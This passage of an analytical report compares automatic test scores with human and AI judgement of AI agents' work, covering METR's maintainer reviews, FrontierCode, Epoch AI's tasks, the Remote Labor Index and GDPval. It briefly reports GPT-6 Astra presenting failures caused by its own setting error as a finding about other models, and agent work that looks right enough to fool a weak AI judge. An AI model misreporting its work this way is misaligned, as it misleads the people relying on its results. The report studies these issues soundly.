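- scoring that a program cannot settle alone, and unstated requirements for a useful result
- self-modification and self-improvement

Some of these would be easy to test. In METR's hidden-function tasks, for example, researchers could give one group of agents 20 queries and another an unlimited number. To test the effect of irreversible mistakes, they could use two versions of the same task, one with an undo command and one without.

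## Work that passes automatic tests but fails human review

Researchers can study two of the remaining features, unstated requirements and the lack of a full automatic score, without altering the task. They grade an agent's finished work with a program, then ask a person whether it is usable. The work is the same both times, so any difference between the two results comes from how it was graded.

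Nearly all of this evidence comes from software projects. A programmer proposes a set of changes to the code, called a patch, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project. Automatic tests check what the changed program does. The maintainer also cares whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions, and comes with adequate tests and documentation of its own.

### Real jobs from METR's own code

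In METR's 2025 experiment on its own repository, only human maintainers marked the attempts, as if they were reviewing a colleague's patch. Kwa and colleagues included issues whether or not a program could check the result. A patch scored 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if the maintainer had small complaints but could merge it anyway, and 1 if it was ready as it stood. The largest gap between scores, from 0.25 to 0.75, separates patches that needed changes before merging from those that could be merged immediately.

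| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: missing folder stops a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min (1.0) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8: reweighting in a statistical routine | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 min | not tried | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (1.0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
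| 10 | 20 min | not tried | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11: comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

METR's formula gives very different predictions of an agent's success rate depending on whether it uses the maintainers' times or the contractors' slower ones. For o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a slope of 0.6, the maintainers' times on the four issues that both groups tried give an average predicted success rate of about 80%, while the contractors' times give about 33%. On those issues, o1's average score was 43%, much closer to the prediction based on the contractors' times.

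Agents resembled the contractors because both lacked a maintainer's context. A maintainer has seen similar bugs before, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. But contractors often didn't know the tools and methods that the repository used, whereas the models knew them but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. The match between contractors' times and agents' results may therefore be partly a coincidence, and it might not hold for agents that navigate large codebases better.

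Every model failed the commenting job (issue 11), although it required hardly any programming. Writing a good comment probably depends on knowing what each file is for and what the next reader will need to know. The maintainer already had this knowledge, while even the contractor's version had a few problems. GPT-4o came closest, with an average score of 0.02 over 12 attempts, which corresponds to a single attempt that earned 0.25.

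Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to mark each attempt, and contractors took eight. On a five-minute job, checking one bad patch can use up most of the time an agent might have saved.

### The same patches marked both ways

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) directly compared automatic tests with human review. It used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each to resolve, and 1.3 hours on average. The issues came from a METR trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. One issue was to write a function that cuts a string by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. The maintainers had written tests for their own code, including 26 for this function. METR ran those tests on patches from an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet,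 which was not given the tests.

The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs (95% confidence interval: 19% to 57%). METR's formula predicts about 44% for a model with a one-hour horizon on tasks of this length. So under automatic scoring, these real issues were about as hard as METR's clean tasks.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches, at most one per issue, and found none that a maintainer could merge as submitted. Four of the 15 had passed the tests.

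| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from errors in the main function, the faults were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed. Most are easy to fix individually, but a patch has to be free of all of them to pass human review, and every patch had at least three.

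A patch that fails review can still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish the four patches that passed the tests, about a third of the time the issues originally took. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes. These are rough guesses by reviewers who had not written the original code, and they exclude the time needed to read a patch and find its faults.

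The sample is too small to show that agents never produce usable patches. If half of all test-passing patches were usable, a sample of four would still contain no usable ones about one time in 16. METR also used a fairly basic agent. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards that a small company's internal code may not need to meet.

### Maintainers' decisions on SWE-bench patches

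For its next, larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bugs and feature requests. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in the second half of 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

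The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, and gave their main reason. METR told them to ignore missing tests. This favoured the agents, because inadequate testing was the most common fault in the earlier study. The main analysis counted patches that had failed the automatic tests as rejected. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one of the issues.

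METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as a measure of how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were and divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. Averaged over the five models, about 57% of patches passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 22%. Dividing 22% by 0.68 gives about 33%, so the corrected gap between the two rates is 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7.

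The gap looks larger when converted to time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes by the automatic tests and about eight minutes by the maintainers' decisions, which METR describes as roughly a sevenfold overstatement. Part of the difference probably comes from strict reviewing, because METR seems to have fitted the horizons to the maintainers' uncorrected decisions. With METR's typical slope, a fall in success from 57% to 22% is equivalent to making tasks about six times longer, compared with about three times longer for a fall to the corrected 33%.

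The correction relies on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. That would put the gap between about 17 and 30 points, and METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognised patches that their project had already merged, which would make the human rate too high and the gap too large. Still, a gap remains even at the low end of that range, and it hardly changed when METR counted any patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that lower standard.

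Reviewers can also be too lenient, and dividing by 0.68 doesn't correct for that. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 patches that coding agents had written to make software run faster and maintainers had merged. Nine brought no significant improvement or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests submitted with the patch also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the patch worked. Human acceptance is closer than a test score to the standard that matters in a workplace, but it doesn't prove that the work does what its author claimed.

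The automatic scores also have errors. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI, which had released the benchmark, reported flawed tests and leakage of the tasks into models' training data. Tests that reject good patches would make METR's count of acceptable work too low, although METR's check on 27 issues suggests that this was rare in its sample. Leakage is harder to allow for, because a model that has memorised the original patch could satisfy both the tests and a maintainer without being any better at new issues.

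### Whether acceptance rose more slowly than test scores

METR found weak evidence that it did. Acceptance rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The result depends heavily on which patches and models are in the analysis:

| Analysis | Gap in level (points) | How much more slowly acceptance rose (points a year) | Standard error of the slowdown |
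|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 24 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Without correcting for reviewer noise | 35 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Best models at their release only | 21 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | 18 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 23 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 43 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

In every row, maintainers accepted far less work than passed the tests. On scikit-learn, however, acceptance rose faster than test scores, and much of the overall slowdown disappears when GPT-5 is excluded. GPT-5 was not the best model when it came out, and its code quality was clearly worse than that of Anthropic's models.

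Even the 9.6-point difference in yearly growth may not mean that agents are improving more slowly at satisfying maintainers. METR's corrected and uncorrected results together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and corrected acceptance by about 18. On average, corrected acceptance was about 58% of the test score. If the quality of test-passing patches had not changed and maintainers had always accepted that share of them, acceptance would have risen by 58% of 28 points, or about 16 points a year, 12 points slower than test scores. The measured difference is slightly smaller. In proportion to its starting level, acceptance grew about as fast as test scores, perhaps a little faster.

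If the share of passing patches that are good enough to merge stays constant, the acceptance rate can barely rise once agents pass nearly all the tests. The reasons for rejection suggest some progress on code quality. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely changed, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

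Time horizons would measure the trend better than percentage points, but the data are too limited for a reliable estimate. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 15 months later, the horizon grew from four minutes to 50 based on the tests and from two minutes to eight based on the maintainers' decisions. That would mean doubling times of about four and eight months, respectively. But most of the horizons based on maintainers' decisions are only a few minutes long, well below the length of most tasks in the benchmark, so they rest on extrapolation. METR's 95% confidence interval for the difference ranges from a doubling time two months shorter under human review to 158 months longer, and METR draws no conclusion from it.

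### Unstated standards and second chances

Unlike most new employees, the agents in METR's studies had only one attempt and no reviewer to tell them what was wrong, whereas the human patches had usually gone through rounds of comments and revision before the projects merged them. METR does not claim that the gap reflects a fundamental limit on agents' abilities, and it expects better instructions to remove many of the problems with style and project standards.

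In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much instructions help. They collected requirements from real code reviews and built 303 repair tasks around them, with one set of tests for the bug and another for the requirement. In one task, the program must reject unsupported data types with an error message that names the type. The agents received each task's requirement in writing, but 221 of the 644 repairs that fixed the bug (34%) still violated the requirement.

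So telling agents the standard doesn't ensure that they meet it, at least for the four models in the study. The 34% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks in which a natural repair could fix the bug and still violate the requirement. They also left out naming and formatting requirements, which are common grounds for complaint and probably easier to follow.

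There is less evidence about how much a chance to revise would help. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, agents seldom fully fixed a failed stage even after being told what was wrong, but those failures were in the software's behavior. Missing documentation or untidy formatting may be much easier to fix once someone has pointed it out. Repeating METR's review with one round of comments, and measuring the maintainers' time as well as their final decisions, would answer the question more directly.

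### Scoring patches by maintainers' criteria

Having maintainers read every patch is slow and would be hard to repeat for each new model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has maintainers write down their standards once so that software can apply them to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of Cognition's benchmark, released in June. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each of 150 tasks, deciding which faults would stop them from merging a patch and which would only lower its quality. Programs check whether the patch works, breaks nothing else and stays within its proper scope, and a language model judges matters such as readability. One check runs the agent's own tests on the old code and requires them to fail, which would catch the empty tests that *Merged, Not Measured* found in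 merged patches.

The agents get a short description of the job and the project's written guidelines on testing and style, so they are told more than the agents in METR's studies, but they still have to infer a lot. In one task, every warning in a program had to go through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the patch, though another reviewer might have accepted it.

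Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more criteria that can block a merge. Many of the new criteria check for thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the instructions do not mention.

| Model | Developer | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53.3% | 42.8% |
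| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | Meta | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | Cognition | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 43.9% | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 44.2% | 17.7% |

The best result since then is 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, from the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

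These scores may understate the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch with any blocking fault scores zero, and an acceptable patch loses points for smaller faults, so the share of acceptable patches is at least as high as the score and may be well above it. The standard may also be stricter than the one that projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the patch that the project merged, often because Cognition's audits found subtle errors in the merged patch. Grading the original human patches by the same criteria would provide a baseline like the one METR used.

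The weaker models' scores fell far more than the strongest models' when the benchmark changed. Eight models that had been within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 were spread over 28 points on version 2.0. The best models may be better at working out what a maintainer wants without being told. But the reference solutions in version 2.0 also change 89% more lines of code on average, so larger tasks could explain some or all of the difference.

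Cognition has a commercial interest in a benchmark that shows how much work remains for coding agents, and it sells one of the models compared. That model ranked sixth of eight on the new version, so the company at least did not design a test that makes its own model look good.

FrontierCode is too new to show a long trend, but a few models have scores on both FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that a program scores. The figures come from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026):

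| Older and newer model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 to SWE-2 | 42.0% to 50.0% | 81.5% to 92.8% | 7.6% to 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 47.5% to 53.3% | 88.8% to 89.9% | 37.3% to 57.9% |

Mergeability seems to lag when compared with some automatic tests but not others. GPT-6 Astra's gain over its predecessor on FrontierCode was much smaller than its gain on Terminal-Bench 4, but larger than its gain on the easier Terminal-Bench 2.1, where both models were already close to 90%. The benchmarks differ in both tasks and grading, so these comparisons can't show which explains the difference in gains. Running only FrontierCode's functional tests on the same patches, for several generations of models, would show whether the gap between working code and mergeable code is closing.

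## Tests taken from real jobs and open-ended judgement

A maintainer can write down much of what makes a patch acceptable, and a program can check part of it. Both are harder to do for a research plan, an advertising video or a reply to a client. Several recent tests are based on this kind of work and rely on people experienced in it to decide what counts as good. They resemble the invented sales question more than METR's older tasks do, although their designers have also removed some of the messiness so that every model gets the same task.

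### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Part of their update extends the time horizon using tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the tasks in the old suite. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. It would grow eightfold at the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives for the earlier chart.

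The new tasks extend the scale at the long end, where human times are least certain because METR had timed people on few of the old suite's longest tasks. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. That figure accounts for random error but not for a consistent mistake in METR's estimates for long tasks. Fithian recommends reading horizons alongside plots of how well the fitted curve matches the results, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks. The update includes an appendix of such diagnostics.

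METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, as METR's own staff do, and METR's researchers score the design. The task has at least four of the 16 messiness factors: it comes from real life, a program alone cannot score it, there is no ready way to check the answer, and a design could meet the stated conditions but be useless in practice. It lacks the factors for live coordination and a changing environment, because the work can be done alone and at any pace.

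METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models of a year ago as "clearly below the bar". Press accounts make the results sound worse. Newsroom America, for example, reported that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR's rating is the better guide because it distinguishes newer models from older ones. The accounts may differ because a design could pass as a reasonable attempt without being one that a busy team would choose to run.

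The change over the year is progress on work that no program can score. But the rating has only a few steps, so it cannot be converted into a doubling time or compared with the growth of the time horizon on clean tasks. A model that moves from "clearly below" to "borderline above" may have improved a great deal or only just enough to change its rating. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

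In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a similar test in September. METR (2026) had ten business days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and gave it five tasks. One used conceptual arguments that people had rated, possibly the same material as in November. Another was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which the score depends mostly on training time.

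Scoring an argument has few of METR's messiness factors. The model has the full text, nothing changes while it reads, and a mistake does no lasting damage. Yet models did worse than people at this task, although they finished week-long software tasks. The 16 factors cover many of the conditions that make judgement necessary, such as unclear scoring and missing feedback, but none measures how hard a question is to judge.

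Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested research judgement in an even simpler form. Each model read 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and chose one from each pair. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. That puts it a little over a third of the way from guessing to human judgement.

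In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so the original 60% was barely distinguishable from luck. The rerun is therefore only weak evidence that models have become worse, but it shows no sign of improvement, even though models advanced quickly in other areas over the same period.

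*TASTE* is almost a clean task. It has a short answer and a stable environment, and a program can compute the score because experts have already judged the proposals. A company could train models on pairs like these as easily as on coding problems if it had enough of them with good labels. Even people are expected to disagree with the existing labels almost a quarter of the time, and the labels record what experts think of the proposals, which could differ from how the research would turn out.

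### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tried to automate its own staff's jobs, with the staff both supplying the tasks and judging the results. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his tasks, and it failed them all. Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

Epoch AI then built a larger set of tasks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that each task had a rubric listing what Epoch AI would expect of an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye thought that every output would have been rejected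 or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

These tasks come from real work and are messier than those in most tests. The model has to gather context, and some of the standards appear only in examples of earlier work. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic after seeing many in Epoch AI's style, it crammed in too much information, while the organisation's designer produced a clean, simple chart. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the job was clearly defined.

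GPT-6 Astra's worst mistake matches one of METR's factors, the difficulty of telling whether an effect came from the agent's own actions. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Nothing in the experiment would have flagged the error, and a program that checked only whether the code ran and the report was complete could have passed the work.

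In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

Three rounds without an acceptable result might look like a plateau, but this way of marking can hide a lot of progress. Suppose that a task has n rubric items and a model meets each with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all of them is qⁿ:

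| Share of items met | All 10 items met | All 20 items met |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 85% | 20% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

A model could go from passing 65% of the items to passing 85% and still produce almost nothing usable on a 20-item task. Most of the gain in finished work comes as the pass rate nears 100%. Real items are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the request fails many of them together, so the true chances of passing every item are probably higher than in the table. Hong and colleagues also warn that the 65% may consist mainly of the easier items. For example, their models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

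Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining set will always look unautomated. The number of tasks handed over to models would then be a better measure of progress than the average score.

The standard may also be higher than the one employees meet in practice. Their first drafts also get revised, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches. Scoring employees' first drafts with the same rubric, without telling the markers who wrote them, would show how much of the missing 35% is due to the models' weaknesses and how much is ordinary revision. With only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation, a few unusually strict rubrics could also lower the average noticeably.

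### Whole freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 finished projects that freelancers had sold on the platform Upwork. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to the technology news site The Decoder. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of their features. Another wanted to see an engagement ring with a different stone.

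An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the whole project. Human evaluators, three per project in the original study, compare the result with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would consider the agent's work at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
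| Manus, the best agent at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The rates for the newer models come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The first reports of Fable 5's result, in July 2026, gave a rate of 16.1%. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and the rate would have been 14.6% even if the model had failed all the rest. The current figure corresponds to 38 successes in 240 projects, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 21%, so the improvement on the 2.5% at launch is far too large to be due to chance.

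But part of the improvement comes from better working conditions. In the first round, agents had one hour for projects that took people 29 hours on average, and their computers lacked much of the relevant software. Brand and Burnham note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the developers had fixed much of this by the time they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. The newest models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. They also worked with a second agent that inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes.

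This critic replaces some of the feedback that messy work lacks. Agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output, and the Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved the results. The older models did not get the same help, so the rise from 4.2% for Opus 4.6 to 8.3% for Opus 4.8 reflects both a better model and a better setup. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, but this was mainly because its output costs more per unit. The Center for AI Safety chose both limits so that few projects would reach them.

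RLI keeps the real-life source, the human marking and the unstated standards of a paying client, but the agent has no client to talk to. Freelancers can ask questions, show drafts and hear that the client has changed her mind, whereas the agent gets a single brief that reviewers have checked for completeness. It therefore has little need to look for missing information, and nothing changes while it works. Brand and Burnham consider this less artificial for freelancing than for an office job, because a freelancer starts with little context anyway.

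The choice of projects limits what the rate can show about remote work in general. Evaluators had to judge each deliverable by looking or listening, so RLI leans heavily towards design, video and audio. Agents are weak at operating graphical software, as METR's comparison of fields also found, so many of the failures may have little to do with vague goals or unstated standards. A reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article cites a breakdown of failures in RLI's early results, in which 45.6% were below professional standard and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, which is a more basic problem than poor judgement.

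The ceiling on the automation rate is also below 100%. On a strict comparison, a second freelancer of equal skill would match or beat the first on somewhat more than half the projects, counting ties, and would pass only those. The instruction to judge as a reasonable client would raise that share, but only a test with human deliverables could show by how much. Fable 5's 15.8% is still well below any plausible human score, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with 100% suggests.

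### Office deliverables

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, gives a much more favourable picture. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a prospective client, using a price spreadsheet and international standards available online. Experts with an average of 14 years of experience devised the tasks. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie.

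BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, won or tied 13.7% of these comparisons. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score at 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% and score 57%, so GPT-5.2 Pro was ahead of the professionals it was compared with on this measure.

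GDPval keeps human marking and some of the unstated standards of professional work, but its tasks are otherwise cleaner than ordinary office work. The instructions and attached files contain what the model needs, apart from facts it can find on the web, and there are no irrelevant documents to search through. The model cannot ask a colleague anything and does not have to consider the employer's policies or strategy. About 5% of the public tasks are set at a time now in the past, such as forecasting the energy market for a period that has ended, and those may be easier than intended for a model with web access.

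Newer scores use a different scale. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs the public GDPval tasks and has an AI judge compare the models' outputs with each other. It then rates each model using Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with 1890. A model should win about 64% of comparisons with a model rated 100 points lower, but no person has a rating on this scale, so we can't tell from the 1890 whether Opus 4.8 is better or worse than a professional. Artificial Analysis (2026) later found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain in efficiency that a comparison of finished documents would miss.

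### One model, two very different scores

In early 2026, GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its comparisons on GDPval and 2.5% on RLI. Both benchmarks gave the model a complete brief and a single attempt, and experts compared its work with a professional's. A rater using METR's 16 factors would probably score typical tasks from the two within a point or two of each other, so messiness as METR defines it explains very little of the difference.

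If METR's formula applies, task length explains part of the gap between the 71% success rate on GDPval and the 2.5% on RLI. RLI projects took people 29 hours on average, compared with seven for GDPval tasks, which is about two doublings. With a slope of 0.6 in log-odds per doubling, that would lower the success rate from 71% to about 42%. Something other than length would have to account for the remaining drop to 2.5%.

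One likely factor is the number of parts that have to be right. The earbuds project needed a 3D model and five animations. If an agent had a 71% chance of getting each part right, independently of the others, it would get all six right only 13% of the time. The medium also matters. GDPval tasks mostly end in text, slides or spreadsheets, which a model can produce by writing code. RLI projects often require professional design software, and the agents had to use alternatives because popular programs such as Photoshop do not run on the Linux computers provided.

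A third benchmark in Brand and Burnham's review, APEX-Agents by the company Mercor, takes its tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The agent works in a file system cluttered with duplicates and unrelated projects.

| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Finished freelance projects | Devised by experts | Devised by experts, then made harder for models |
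| Information provided | Only what is needed | Only what is needed | Much more than is needed |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Usual output | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers |
| Marking | Experts compare with human work | Experts compare with human work | AI checks a list of facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

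The shortest tasks have neither the highest nor the lowest score. Several features of APEX-Agents could explain its low score. Agents have to search cluttered files for the right document, which is a form of information seeking. Its developers used language models to make the tasks harder, and each answer has to satisfy a list of facts. Running the same tasks with only the relevant files would show how much the clutter lowers the score.

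The choice of scale also affects which benchmark seems to be improving faster. The best score on GDPval rose by 60 percentage points in about 19 months, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 Pro, or about three points a month. On RLI it rose by 13 points in about eight months, or less than two a month. But RLI improved faster when measured by the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures), which doubled about every 2.8 months, compared with about every 4.6 months on GDPval. Odds are usually the better measure when one score is close to zero, but RLI's starting point was only six projects, and the later agents had better working conditions.

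Low benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence of slow progress, and high scores are poor evidence that an occupation is close to automation. Brand and Burnham expect AI agents to become more useful in practice as scores rise on all three benchmarks. They think even near-perfect scores would mean that people delegate more of their tasks and spend more time planning and checking, because the benchmarks don't cover the rest of the job.

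A much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks based on the US government's descriptions of occupations. It found little evidence of sudden jumps in ability on narrow groups of tasks. Abilities mostly improved continuously and broadly. That counts against the idea that AI improves quickly on some tasks and not at all on others, but the study covered only text-based work that a language model could plausibly do. RLI's video projects and Epoch AI's pilot experiment would probably have fallen outside that range.

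### When an AI does the marking

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so developers are tempted to replace the experts with a model. The Center for AI Safety tried this on RLI with an agent that opened the deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers set the agent's threshold so that its average acceptance rate for four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then used it to evaluate two newer models.

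| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost correctly but overstated their improvement on messy work by a factor of about three. The rate rose from the older models to Opus 4.8 by five percentage points according to the human evaluators and by about 16 according to the judge.

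A deliverable from GPT-5.5 illustrates the likely cause. Asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes to discover this, and agents are bad at operating such software. Newer models may be better at producing work that looks right at a glance, and so might fool a weak judge more often with each generation.

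The problem probably affects other benchmarks less. Checking a list of facts, as the AI judge does for APEX-Agents, requires less skill than inspecting a 3D model. On GDPval, OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with experts only about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, but still did not consider the grader a full substitute for experts. Neither check shows whether the judge's errors grow as the models improve, which is the most important question when measuring a trend.

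Human judges who see a finished advertisement for a few minutes may reward polish more than a client who has to use it would. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how GDPval and RLI get experts to judge as paying customers and look past superficial features. Epoch AI's staff have an advantage as judges because they would have to use the work themselves.

### Human time outside software

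The obvious way to compare these tests with METR's would be to calculate a time horizon for each. RLI has the necessary data, because the freelancers reported how long their projects took, with a median of 11.5 hours. Brand and Burnham found that the reported hours correlate well with what clients paid, which suggests the reports are roughly right.

But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took humans, agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly as the time increased. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a skilled professional does quickly. In a related result, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs. So even within software, how a job's size relates to its difficulty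 for an agent may depend on which jobs are in the sample.

A time horizon is almost meaningless when success rates barely change with task length. If METR's usual slope of 0.6 applied to RLI, Fable 5's 15.8% success rate on projects with a median length of 11.5 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 1.7 hours. With a flatter slope of 0.1, the same success rate would imply a horizon of less than half a second.

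The mismatch also appears when the same model takes both tests. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, so the formula predicts that it would succeed on about half of tasks as long as the median RLI project, but it succeeded on 4% of the projects. This gap in the level of performance includes the effects of visual software, multiple deliverables and a client's taste, which the data cannot separate. The gap also cannot be converted into a delay in months, because that calculation needs a horizon on both kinds of work.

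## Records of agents used on everyday work

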